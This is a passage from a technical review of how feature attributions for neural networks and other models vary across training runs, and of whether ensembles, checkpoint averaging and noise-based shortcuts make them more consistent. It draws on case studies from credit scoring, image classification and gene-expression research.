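The first two operations give the same result when the attribution method is linear, meaning that the attribution of a sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions. Input gradients, integrated gradients and exact SHAP values are all linear. LIME is too, if it fits an ordinary linear model to the same perturbed inputs for every network.

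The average of the networks' gradients equals the gradient of their averaged prediction, but the two can differ if the analyst applies a nonlinear step to the gradients before averaging. Suppose that raising an input by one unit raises the output by 2 in one network and lowers it by 2 in another. The averaged prediction doesn't respond to the input, so its gradient is 0. An analyst who takes absolute values before averaging gets 2 instead, which could rank that input first.

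For classifiers, attributions can also depend on whether the ensemble averages logits or probabilities. Suppose one network gives a class a probability of 0.98 with a logit gradient of (4, 0), and another gives it 0.5 with a logit gradient of (0, 1). The averaged logit has gradient (2, 0.5), so the first input ranks higher. The gradient of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the logit's gradient, so the averaged probability has a gradient of about (0.04, 0.125), and the second input ranks higher. If the ensemble decides by majority vote, its output is constant except where it jumps between classes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Averaged attributions are then only a substitute for an explanation of the vote.

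Averaging weights is riskier, because hidden units in separate runs may not correspond. Suppose one network computes $\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2)$, with one hidden unit for each term, and a second network is identical except that the two units are swapped. Averaging their outputs or gradients changes nothing, since both networks compute the same function. But averaging their weights gives two hidden units that both receive $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and have outgoing weights of 0, so the merged network returns 0 for every input. Madhyastha and Jain avoided this problem by averaging weights within one run, where the units stay in the same positions.

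The right way to combine training runs also depends on which model makes the decisions. An attribution averaged across runs is of little use to an applicant rejected by a bank's single network, but it may suit a biologist who wants to learn about genes.

### How much agreement averaging adds

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the starting weights. They trained another 500 per dataset that differed by one training example. They then compared input gradients between 24 networks drawn from each set. As a baseline, they compared a single network's gradients on different test cases. The table gives average top-5 overlap.

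| Dataset | Different cases, same network | Same case, different seeds | Same case, one training example changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Two networks trained on the German Credit data shared, on average, just over one of their top five features for the same applicant, hardly more than a single network's explanations of two different applicants shared. On the seizure data, changing the random seed altered the explanation as much as changing the patient did. Networks trained on the Adult data agreed far more, so a single figure for the instability of neural networks would mean little.

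Black and colleagues then drew 24 ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 networks and averaged the members' gradients. Averaging roughly doubled agreement across their main measures, and larger ensembles agreed more. They describe the increase as linear in the number of networks, but it must level off because a correlation cannot exceed 1. By the averaging formula, the German Credit rank correlation of 0.25 would rise to about 0.63 with five networks and 0.87 with twenty.

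They also let an ensemble abstain when its members' votes were too close. They used a two-sided test, with a 5% threshold, of whether the leading class could have won by coin tosses. With two classes, five coin tosses would give a unanimous vote 6.25% of the time, so an ensemble of five always abstains. In an ensemble of ten, at least nine members must agree. Ensembles of twenty abstained on 16.5% of German Credit applicants and on 1.4–3.6% of cases in the other datasets. Whenever two ensembles in the experiments both made a prediction for the same case, their predictions agreed.

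Abstaining also made attributions more consistent, most clearly on the German Credit dataset. Part of that gain comes from leaving out the unstable cases, and the applicants in those cases get neither a decision nor an explanation.

Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can give the same label to every input and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. They start with any bounded, reasonably smooth function, then add a large positive constant wherever the first classifier's label is positive and a large negative constant wherever it is negative. The sign of the resulting function matches the first classifier's labels, but its gradients come from the arbitrary function. The theorem applies only when classifiers are compared by their labels, because two networks that assigned the same probabilities everywhere would also have the same gradients.

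In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks of each design and computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each image's attribution map, dividing the length of the average map by the length of the map of standard deviations across networks. Thirty maps of pure noise would score about 0.18 rather than zero, because averaging them does not cancel the noise completely.

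The ratio can be turned into an expected agreement. If $s^2$ is the squared ratio minus the 1/30 that noise contributes, the cosine similarity between two averages of $M$ maps is about

$$\frac{Ms^2}{1+Ms^2}.$$

The table applies this to the average ratios for ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Grad-CAM weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

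| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied similarity, single networks | Implied similarity, averages of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.36 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 1.17 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

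Woerl and colleagues write that averaging can remove the artefacts of initialisation. For most methods, an average of 30 networks comes close, but SHAP maps would still differ visibly. With another design, VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the SHAP ratio was only 0.25, and two averages of 30 networks each would have a similarity of about 0.5. Grad-CAM scores high, but its maps are coarse, which leaves fewer ways for them to differ. Woerl and colleagues still found pairs of networks whose Grad-CAM maps could lead a reader to different conclusions.

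Starting all the networks from the same weights raised the gradient's ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images matters too. In small networks trained on pictures of clothes, wider layers raised the ratio, while extra depth and nonlinear units lowered it. As Woerl and colleagues note, averaging over seeds does not address the choice of network design.

Watson and colleagues found that ensembles, like single networks, can be inconsistent. This is compatible with these results because their classifier-based test is so strict that two averages with a similarity of 0.9 could still fail it.

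### Getting more from fewer runs

Training 20 or 30 networks often takes too much compute. Ley and colleagues looked for ensembles that need less, using 1,000 networks for each of five financial datasets. Their strictest measure is the probability that two ensembles give a person the same top five features with the same signs. On a dataset about loan defaults, the median probability rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ordinary ensembles of 20. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loans, it started near zero and took 12 networks to reach about 40%.

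One of their shortcuts adds Gaussian noise to the first layer of a trained network many times and averages the outputs of the perturbed copies. Another uses the fact that a path of low loss often connects two trained networks. If $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the weights of the two networks, the path is

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\omega_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2\omega_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

where training adjusts the middle point $\theta$ to keep the loss low all the way along. The ensemble averages the outputs of networks sampled from the path. This avoids the trouble with averaging weights, because every sampled network works on its own.

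The table shows the same strict measure for SmoothGrad attributions, with four trained networks in every ensemble.

| Dataset | Single network | Ordinary ensemble | Added noise | Connecting paths | Noise and paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Adult Income | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Default Credit | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
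| Give Me Some Credit | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With input gradients, the combined method needed only two trained networks to reach 40% on HELOC. For a version of SHAP on German Credit, however, connecting paths lowered the score from 0.27 to 0.22.

The experiments measure only agreement, not recovery, and agreement kept rising with the amount of noise even after test accuracy had started to fall. Ley and colleagues therefore limited the noise to a level that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the example of two identical inputs, adding noise to the weights (1.7, 0.3) and averaging the copies gives (1.7, 0.3) again, so the ranking still depends on the seed. Averaging along a straight path from (1.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 1.7) gives (1, 1), but so does averaging the two ends alone. Neither shortcut improves on the ordinary ensemble in a linear model, so the extra agreement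 in real networks must come from smoothing their nonlinear parts.

Combining checkpoints takes even less computation, since training produces them anyway. In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained networks from five random starts on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They compared the importance scores from each run's best checkpoint with the scores averaged over all its checkpoints. Averaging made the runs agree much better on the digits but only slightly better on CIFAR-10.

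A simple model suggests why the benefit varies. Suppose that 30% of the variance in a checkpoint's scores is common to all runs, 30% is specific to its run and persists throughout training, and 40% fluctuates between checkpoints. Single checkpoints from two runs then correlate at 0.3. Averaging over many checkpoints within each run removes the fluctuation and raises the correlation to at most 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Raising it further requires averaging over more runs. On CIFAR-10, most of the disagreement may have come from the persistent differences between runs.

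### Whether ensembles find more of the true features

Gyawali and colleagues also simulated datasets with 1,000 examples and 500 correlated features to test recovery of the 25 features that affected the outcome. They selected features using knockoffs, which are artificial copies that keep the correlations of the real features but have no effect of their own. A feature counts as a discovery only if its importance exceeds its knockoff's by a threshold, set so that on average at most 20% of discoveries are false.

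For each dataset, one study trained networks with three depths and 100 strengths of an L1 penalty, and saved 300 checkpoints of each network, for 90,000 candidates. At a medium signal strength, the candidate with the lowest cross-validated loss found 52.7% of the true features. Averaging the importance scores of the 500 candidates with the lowest loss raised this to 55.9%. Averaging 500 candidates chosen instead by statistical leverage, a measure of how unusual and influential each set of scores is, raised it to 60.0%. In a dataset with 25 true features, these percentages are about 13.2, 14.0 and 15.0 discoveries. The improvement is modest, and it combines the effects of averaging over checkpoints, depths and penalties.

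The number of selected features also rose on real data, from 46 to 61 proteins in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Gyawali and colleagues interpret this as greater statistical power. That is reasonable if the knockoffs imitate the real features well, but even then, up to about 12 of the 61 would be false discoveries on average, and nobody knows which. Averaging over every checkpoint, without choosing among them, found only 8 proteins. Many checkpoints in those runs were poor, so an ensemble needs a criterion for which ones to include.

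Janizek, Dincer and colleagues built 240 datasets with planted features in *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response* (2025, first posted in 2021). The inputs were independent numbers, numbers in correlated groups, or real, correlated gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The planted rules ranged from a simple sum to combinations in which one feature mattered only when another was present. Every method recovered the features perfectly when the rule was linear and the inputs were independent. With real gene measurements and nonlinear rules, every method, including neural networks interpreted with SHAP, did poorly, and results varied widely.

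Janizek and colleagues then built ensembles for these hardest cases from models trained on bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement from the original data). The ensembles' attributions varied less and ranked the planted features significantly higher on average. The researchers' explanation is that spurious correlations cancel over repeated training while the true signal remains.

Averaging across bootstrap samples reduces the effect of coincidences peculiar to one sample. A coincidence in the original dataset tends to reappear in most samples drawn from it. Averaging then preserves it, like any other error that all the runs share, and only new data can reveal it.

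In an application to real data, Janizek and colleagues studied which genes affect the response of leukaemia cells to pairs of drugs. They first compared several classes of model by cross-validation. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, performed better in 53 of its 60 comparisons, so they interpreted an ensemble of XGBoost models rather than neural networks. They added models until the attributions were stable. These attributions highlighted a group of genes related to how blood cells mature, but there is no known answer to check them against.

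### Disagreement across classes of model

An ensemble of similar networks can give a stable interpretation that a different kind of model would not support. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) compared SHAP values from four tree-based methods and logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only test cases that all five models labelled the same way. The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. For people in the Adult income data, SHAP attributed XGBoost's predictions mostly to marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression's to education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from the two models.

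A smaller comparison included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the class of model is the main cause of disagreement. The table suggests otherwise for neural networks, since two neural networks agree hardly better than a neural network and a tree-based model. If averaging removed all the variation within each class, the correlation between two classes' averages would be roughly $r_{AB}/\sqrt{r_Ar_B}$, where $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between classes and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are those within them. This gives 0.81 for neural networks and trees, and 0.68 for linear models and trees. Ensembles of neural networks and trees should therefore agree much better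 than single models do, though still not perfectly.

In the study, XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. XGBoost doesn't sample rows or columns at random by default, so changing the seed most likely produced the same model. The correlation is therefore probably not strong evidence for the effect of model class.

Some of the gap between trees and linear models has a less troubling explanation, which is that the linear model fits worse. It gives feature $j$ a SHAP value of $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average, so the value cannot depend on any other feature. A tree-based model can represent an outcome that depends on the product of education and experience, but a linear model can't. The two may assign the same label to a person, but in that case their scores must differ somewhere. Logistic regression was also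 less accurate on average, at 79% against about 82% for the trees. An analyst therefore has grounds for leaving the linear model out.

Averaging explanations over training runs did not bring different architectures into close agreement in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, published in April 2026. The researchers froze six networks pre-trained on photographs and trained a small final network on each to predict how authentic people would judge an image to be. They repeated this ten times per architecture with new seeds and new data splits. Grad-CAM maps from the same architecture correlated at 0.78 to 0.99. Correlations between architectures were much lower, even after the researchers averaged each architecture's ten maps. For most pairs of architectures, the correlations were close to zero when the maps came from a method that masks small patches of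 the image.

Two of the six networks, both VGGs, predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality, which correlates closely with people's authenticity ratings. Their maps therefore mainly show what the networks use to judge quality rather than authenticity, and including them in an average would mix two kinds of evidence. The other four networks' maps also disagreed. The experiment used only one pre-training run per architecture, so it cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the particular run.

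An ensemble of all 60 models predicted the ratings better than any single model, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.64 for the best architecture. Combining architectures therefore helped prediction even though their explanations disagreed. But testing the combined map by retraining the same six architectures would overstate how reproducible it is. If maps from different architectures correlate at 0.1 and each architecture repeats its own map perfectly, two ensembles of the same six would produce identical maps, while ensembles of two different sets of six would produce maps that correlate at 0.4.

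### Reporting what all good models share

An average across training runs does not show how much the runs differed. In studies that average gene rankings, the resulting list may not match the ranking from any fitted model. The simplest fix is to report the spread alongside the average. A more ambitious one is to work out how important each feature could be across models that predict about equally well.

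For linear models this range has an exact answer. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99, let $x_3$ be independent of both, and let all three have variance 1. The target is $x_1+x_2+0.1x_3$ plus noise of variance 1, so the lowest possible mean squared error is 1. Now consider every linear model whose error is at most 1.01:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of $x_1$ | 0.29 | 1.71 |
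| Weight of $x_2$ | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| Sum of the two | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| Weight of $x_3$ | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The data determine the joint effect of the two correlated inputs quite precisely but provide little information about how to divide it between them. Every good model ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, but good models disagree about which of the two ranks higher. An analyst can report this as a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked. Thackshanaramana describes a 2023 proposal by Laberge and colleagues to summarise competing models by this kind of consensus. The impossibility result for collinear inputs applies only to complete rankings, so it does not rule out a partial order.

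A drawback is that the conclusions depend on how much extra error the analyst tolerates. Allowing 4% instead of 1% doubles the width of every range, and the weight of $x_1$ can then be anything from −0.42 to 2.42, so even its sign is uncertain. The conclusions also depend on the class of model, since allowing nonlinear models could widen the ranges further.

Nobody can list all the neural networks that perform well. Retraining with new seeds finds only those that gradient descent tends to reach, so the observed range is likely to be too narrow. Requiring every run to agree, on the other hand, can be too strict, and becomes stricter as runs are added. If 95% of runs rank one feature above another, ten independent runs will all do so 60% of the time, but a hundred will almost never. Requiring a fixed share of runs to agree, such as 90%, doesn't become stricter as the number of runs grows.

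Researchers can also report agreement separately for each prediction. Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlations between all pairs of models that label a case the same way. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89% of the time when their average was above 0.7, but only 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, so they may not carry over to other data. A bank could still use such a score to decide which applicants' explanations need a warning.

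## Gene studies refitted many times

Gene activity data are among the hardest tests of an interpretation, partly because a study can measure far more genes than it has patients. For example, one published cancer study measured 22,835 genes in 915 patients. A linear model of data that size has 21,920 more weights than patients, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Many genes also switch on and off together. If two genes have a correlation of 0.99, separating their effects takes about 50 times as many patients as it would if they were uncorrelated.

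The interpretation is often the published result. Researchers fit the model to report the genes it ranks highest, and other laboratories use the list to decide which genes to study.

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer datasets and developed gene lists from subsets of different sizes. Lists developed independently from 600 samples shared only 17% of their genes on average. Predicted outcomes agreed far more from list to list, reaching 95% agreement at 300 samples.

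### Ten thousand linear models

Bensmail (*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, 2026) measured how the strength of a penalty changes such a list. The October version describes 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish 9,186 tumour samples from 727 normal tissue samples, using the 1,000 genes whose activity varied most. These are linear models, not neural networks, because the logit is a weighted sum of the gene activities.

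Bensmail split the samples into training and test sets in 100 ways and, for each split, fitted one model at each of 100 strengths of an L2 penalty. Such a model has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty strength, and every fit converged, so the random seed does not affect the result, and two models from the same split can differ only because of the penalty.

Average accuracy was 98.4%, compared with about 93% for always answering "tumour". Strongly penalised models were on average 0.21 percentage points more accurate than weakly penalised ones, and were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. Yet the two ends of the range shared only about 34 of their top 50 genes by average attribution. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 of the strongly penalised models in 73 splits and of the weakly penalised ones in none. For CCK the counts were 2 and 87.

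The list of genes changed gradually, mostly over a 100- to 1,000-fold range of penalties. Software usually expresses the penalty as its inverse, $C$, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty. The default search in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, covers the whole range of $C$ over which the list changes.

Strong penalties also gave more reproducible gene lists. Bensmail counted the genes that entered the top 50 in at least 70% of the splits. With LIME, there were 45 such genes at the strongly penalised end and 30 at the weakly penalised end. With SHAP, there were 35 and 27.

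Bensmail did not establish the reason, but the mathematics of the penalty suggests one. Under a very strong penalty, each gene's weight becomes roughly proportional to the difference between its average activity in tumours and in normal tissue. That difference is calculated separately for each gene, so correlations between genes hardly affect it. A weak penalty lets the model fit the genes jointly, and small chance differences between samples can then shift weight from one gene to another.

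A linear regression example shows the size of the effect. Suppose two genes each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their covariances with the outcome are 1.00 and 0.90 in one sample, and 0.95 and 0.95 in another. Without a penalty, the weights change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). With a penalty of $\lambda=10$, they change only from (0.085, 0.075) to (0.080, 0.080).

Data from individual collection sites fit this explanation. Bensmail took the twelve genes most characteristic of strong penalties and the twelve most characteristic of weak ones, then compared tumours with normal tissue separately at 30 sites. Ten of the strong-penalty genes differed in the same direction at most sites, but only five of the weak-penalty genes did. Several of the other seven weak-penalty genes had higher expression in tumours at some sites and lower expression at others, as a marker of tissue type would.

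### What an averaged panel contains

Many gene studies average attributions over several fitted models and publish the top-ranked genes, which biologists call a panel. Bensmail simulated 50 practitioners who do this. Each drew ten splits, took the models at ten values of $C$ between 0.01 and 10 for each split, averaged the 100 attribution vectors, and reported the top 50 genes.

To find out whether any model supports such a panel, Bensmail defines panel provenance as the largest share of the panel that appears in the top genes of any one fitted model:

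$$\text{provenance}(P)=\max_i\frac{|P\cap T_i|}{|P|},$$

where $P$ is the panel and $T_i$ is the set of top genes in model $i$. Suppose a panel contains genes A, B, C and D, and two models have the top genes A, B, C, E and A, D, F, G. Each gene in the panel has support from some model, but the provenance is only 3/4.

The simulated panels shared 41 of their 50 genes with the closest model under LIME, and 42 under SHAP. Two models from the same end of the range shared more, 46 to 48 of their top 50, under SHAP, which involves no random sampling for linear models.

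The model that came closest depended on where the practitioner had placed the grid of $C$ values. Each grid in the table has ten values and a nominal width of three powers of ten. The last two columns show how many of the reproducible genes that were found only at one end of the range reached the panel.

| Centre of the grid ($C$) | Closest model (median $C$) | Strong-penalty genes (11) | Weak-penalty genes (4) |
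|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

Across 350 simulated practitioners, the centre of the grid and the closest model had a correlation of 0.88 on a logarithmic scale and a rank correlation of 0.92. Part of this correlation is automatic because the closest model has to come from the practitioner's own grid. Picking a model at random from each grid would give a correlation of about 0.7.

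The change in the selected genes is stronger evidence. Bensmail compared grids centred at 0.01 and at 10, whose models differed in average accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. If a researcher set aside the 25 genes common to the whole range and chose the next ten from each grid for experiments, the two shortlists would share only 2.4 genes on average. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 panels from the original grid.

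For 43 of the 50 practitioners, the panel also combined genes from the two ends more fully than any of the models they had averaged. These 43 had therefore measured the accuracy of models whose top genes differed slightly from the ones they reported.

Selecting genes by how often they recur did not solve the problem. Keeping only genes that were in the top 50 of at least 70% of the models left a panel of 24. All 24 were present in a single model, but the panel included none of the 11 strong-penalty genes. Only one of the ten grid values was at the strong-penalty end, so a gene found only there could not reach 70%.

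These results apply to analysts who average over the whole grid. Someone who chooses a single penalty and interprets that model would get a different list, and Bensmail has not measured which penalties analysts usually choose. The simulation also averages signed attributions, whereas many studies average absolute values. Bensmail, who declares UK patent applications covering the method, recommends that studies report the grid and where the panel came from.

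### A deep network with a reversed minority

Bensmail also trained a deep network on the same samples, with 100 seeds for each split. Most runs agreed, and the average cosine similarity of their SHAP attributions was 0.86. But in 79 splits, two to seven runs had reversed attributions, and the most opposed pair had a cosine similarity of −0.96. The reversed runs were about as accurate as the rest, at 98.6% against 98.7%. Someone who trained a single network would have about a 1 in 40 chance of getting reversed attributions.

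The reversal may not reflect any difference in the networks' predictions. The network has one logit for each class, and the predicted probability depends only on the difference between them. Suppose that for one gene with activity $x$, the logits for "normal" and "tumour" are $-x$ and $x$ in one run, and $-3x$ and $-x$ in another. The difference is $2x$ in both, so the runs make identical predictions, but the gradient of the "tumour" logit is 1 in one run and −1 in the other. Bensmail applied SHAP to the "tumour" logit. LIME, applied to the probability, showed no reversed group. Applying SHAP to the difference between the logits would remove this ambiguity without retraining.

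Boosted trees trained with different seeds agreed more closely, with an average SHAP similarity of 0.98. Of 16 genes specific to strongly penalised regressions, 13 appeared among the top 50 in at least 70% of the tree models, but neither of the two genes specific to weakly penalised regressions did. The genes from the strongly penalised regressions are therefore not just a by-product of the L2 penalty, although agreement between two kinds of model does not show that the genes cause anything.

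### A published workflow refitted 20 times

The tumour task is fairly easy, and it has about ten samples per gene. Bensmail also reconstructed Lewis and Kemp's 2021 study of a harder task, predicting from gene activity whether a tumour will resist radiation. That study uses the 915 patients and 22,835 genes mentioned at the start. Bensmail refitted the workflow to 20 random divisions of the patients, so each refit used different training data.

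The refits predicted moderately well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81. On average, two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes, compared with about 0.1 for random lists, so the overlap reflects some common signal. However, the average cosine similarity between their signed attributions was only 0.018.

Each refit explained its own test patients, which could have caused the disagreement. Bensmail checked this by comparing explanations of 40 patients at a time:

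| What differed | Jaccard index, top 50 genes |
|---|---|
| Patients only | 0.89 |
| Models only | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.10 |

The models were therefore responsible. A second version of the data, processed independently, gave nearly the same overlap.

Averaging the 20 refits produced a 50-gene panel with a provenance of 0.46, since the closest refit had 23 of the panel's genes in its top 50. No panel gene was in the top 50 of all 20 refits, and each was in the top 50 of 7.4 refits on average. Bensmail built this panel from the refits, so these figures describe the workflow and not the list Lewis and Kemp published.

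Longer gene lists overlapped more between refits. With 500 genes per refit, the average Jaccard index rose to 0.58, but the closest refit contained only 28% of the averaged panel.

### Networks built from biological pathways

Some neural networks have hidden units that stand for known biological entities, such as genes or pathways (groups of genes that work together). Researchers connect two units only if the entities they stand for have a known biological relationship, then rank the units by importance. Each unit has a name that stays the same between runs, so researchers don't have to work out which hidden units match.

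Units named after biological pathways can still vary in importance when a network is retrained. In *Modeling transcriptomic age using knowledge-primed artificial neural networks*, Holzscheck, Falckenhayn and colleagues (2021) predicted people's ages from gene activity in 887 skin samples, using a network with 50 pathways. In early tests the network relied heavily on one or a few pathways, and which ones varied greatly with the starting weights.

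Holzscheck and colleagues responded by making every pathway predict age on its own as well. Their loss was

$$0.6\times\text{error of the final prediction}+0.4\times\text{error of the pathway predictions}.$$

This made the pathway units much more consistent between runs. Averaging the outputs of ten networks stabilised them further and cut the median error by about 0.3 years, to 4.7 years. The final networks also used weight decay and dropout, but the study does not compare stability with and without them.

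The extra term in the loss changes what the pathway scores mean. If two pathways contain the same information about age, a network trained only on its final prediction can use either one and ignore the other. The extra term requires both to predict age, so both become active in every run. The scores then describe how much each pathway could contribute, which is more stable than how much one network uses it. Most pathways tracked age better than a control group of 150 random genes, and the leading pathways were only slightly ahead of the rest.

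In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained a published network, P-NET, with 50 new seeds. P-NET uses the mutations of 1,013 prostate cancer patients to predict whether the cancer has spread. The retrained networks predicted about as well as the original, and many units kept similar scores, but others changed considerably. In the fifth and sixth layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. Results were much less stable for DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, where the correlation between two runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98.

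Esser-Skala and Fortelny then trained P-NET on randomly shuffled labels. The networks could no longer predict new cases, but their importance scores were still reproducible across seeds and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real labels. This happened because of the network's wiring: units that many paths pass through tend to get high scores whatever the data contain. If they had only retrained the networks with new seeds, this artefact would have looked like a reliable finding.

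As a correction, Esser-Skala and Fortelny subtracted the average score under shuffled labels from the average score under real ones. The androgen receptor gene, known for its role in prostate cancer, kept a high score. The score of TP53, a gene involved in many cancers, became negative. In a further test on four types of cancer, uncorrected scores correlated between cancers at 0.55 to 0.83, and corrected scores at −0.02 to 0.47. They take this as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. That may be true, but subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers correlations.

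Such controls were rare at the time. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 models of this type and found only one that had been trained in replicates and only one that had been compared with shuffled labels.

### Half a million variants and ten networks

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, used a far larger sample. They predicted height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study. They trained ten networks of the same design on the participants' data in different orders and, according to one of the paper's two descriptions, with different starting weights.

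For each variant, Reynolds and Pan divided the standard deviation of its importance across the ten networks by its average importance. The median ratio was between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the attribution method, so a typical variant's importance varied by about 40% from run to run.

The ratio would be about 0.76 if a variant's importance were the absolute value of pure Gaussian noise, so the networks did better than noise. But Reynolds and Pan averaged absolute attributions over about 33,000 people, which can lower the ratio even for a variant with no effect. The median also mainly describes unimportant variants, which make up most of the half million. The overlap between the networks' highest-ranked variants would be more useful to a geneticist, but Reynolds and Pan do not report it.

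SmoothGrad had little effect on stability, lowering the ratio from about 0.46 to 0.43 for three methods and raising it from 0.38 to 0.41 for the plain gradient. Reynolds and Pan conclude that stability depends more on the attribution method than on the network's depth, but their figures do not clearly support this. For the plain gradient, the ratio was about 0.29 with two hidden layers and 0.36 with four, a difference as large as the one between methods.

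They also tested recovery by adding 400 artificial variants with known links to height. The table shows the share of these that ranked in the top 1% in one network and in a standard test that examines one variant at a time.

| Type of effect | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy of the variant adds the same amount | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
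| One copy has the full effect | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Only two copies have an effect | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Two variants act only in combination | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

SmoothGrad therefore improved recovery much more than stability. Even so, the network's attributions missed most of the effects that were not simple. The artificial variants were easier to find than real ones in one respect, because they lacked the strong correlations that real variants have with their neighbours on the chromosome.

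To estimate false discoveries, Reynolds and Pan trained another network on the real variants plus an equal number of decoys, made by shuffling genotypes between people. When the plain gradient was used to rank variants, the top 1% contained so few decoys that the estimated precision was 92%. This probably overstates how well the method identifies causal variants. A variant that has no effect on height but lies next to one that does is still correlated with height, so it can rank high and count as a success, whereas its decoy has lost that correlation through shuffling.

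### Searching for a different set of genes

In *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, Chak and Anderson (2026) searched for accurate networks that rank different genes highest, rather than relying on new seeds alone. They first trained ten ordinary networks on METABRIC, a collection of breast cancer data, and ranked the genes by the size of their input weights. The ten lists of 25 genes contained 65 different genes, nine of which were in all ten lists.

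They then trained three more networks in sequence, penalising each one for ranking highly any gene that was in the top 25 of an earlier network in the sequence. The sequence began with an ordinary network from a separate run. No two of the new networks shared a top-25 gene. Their test accuracies were 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6%, all within the ordinary networks' range of 77.5% to 83.6%.

Of the 75 genes on the new lists, 26 also appeared in the top 25 of at least one of the ten ordinary networks, which contradicts Chak and Anderson's conclusion that the new lists share no genes with the ordinary ones. The other 49 were new, which is still a striking number. The third network is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. The part of its loss that penalises using many genes was about seven times as large as in the ordinary networks, so its top 25 probably account for less of what it computes.

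The size of an input weight is an unreliable guide to how much a network uses a gene, because rescaling weights between layers can leave the network's output unchanged. The penalty may therefore have pushed some genes down the list even though the networks still used them. A deletion test on each list of 25 genes would show whether the networks depend on different genes.

### Noise, or several sets with the same information

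One interpretation is that the variation in all these lists is noise, and that each model poorly estimates a single correct list because it has too little data. If so, the lists should become more alike with more patients, and until then averaging over runs should help. Kim's results are consistent with this, since the overlap between lists grew steadily with the number of samples. The refits of Lewis and Kemp's workflow also look noisy. The similarity between single refits is 0.018, so one would have to average the signed attributions from roughly 220 refits to reach a similarity of 0.8 with a second such average. Even then, the average could reflect chance features of those 915 patients.

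Alternatively, several sets of genes may carry the same information, so no amount of data would favour one of them. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (2010) makes this idea precise with the Markov boundary, a set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome and that loses this property if any variable is removed. If two genes are exact copies of each other and one of them predicts a disease, each gene alone is a Markov boundary. Adding the second gene to a list that already has the first doesn't improve prediction. *Expanding the Understanding of Biases in Development of Clinical-Grade Molecular Signatures* (2011) recommends searching for all such sets, partly to separate statistical instability from true equivalence.

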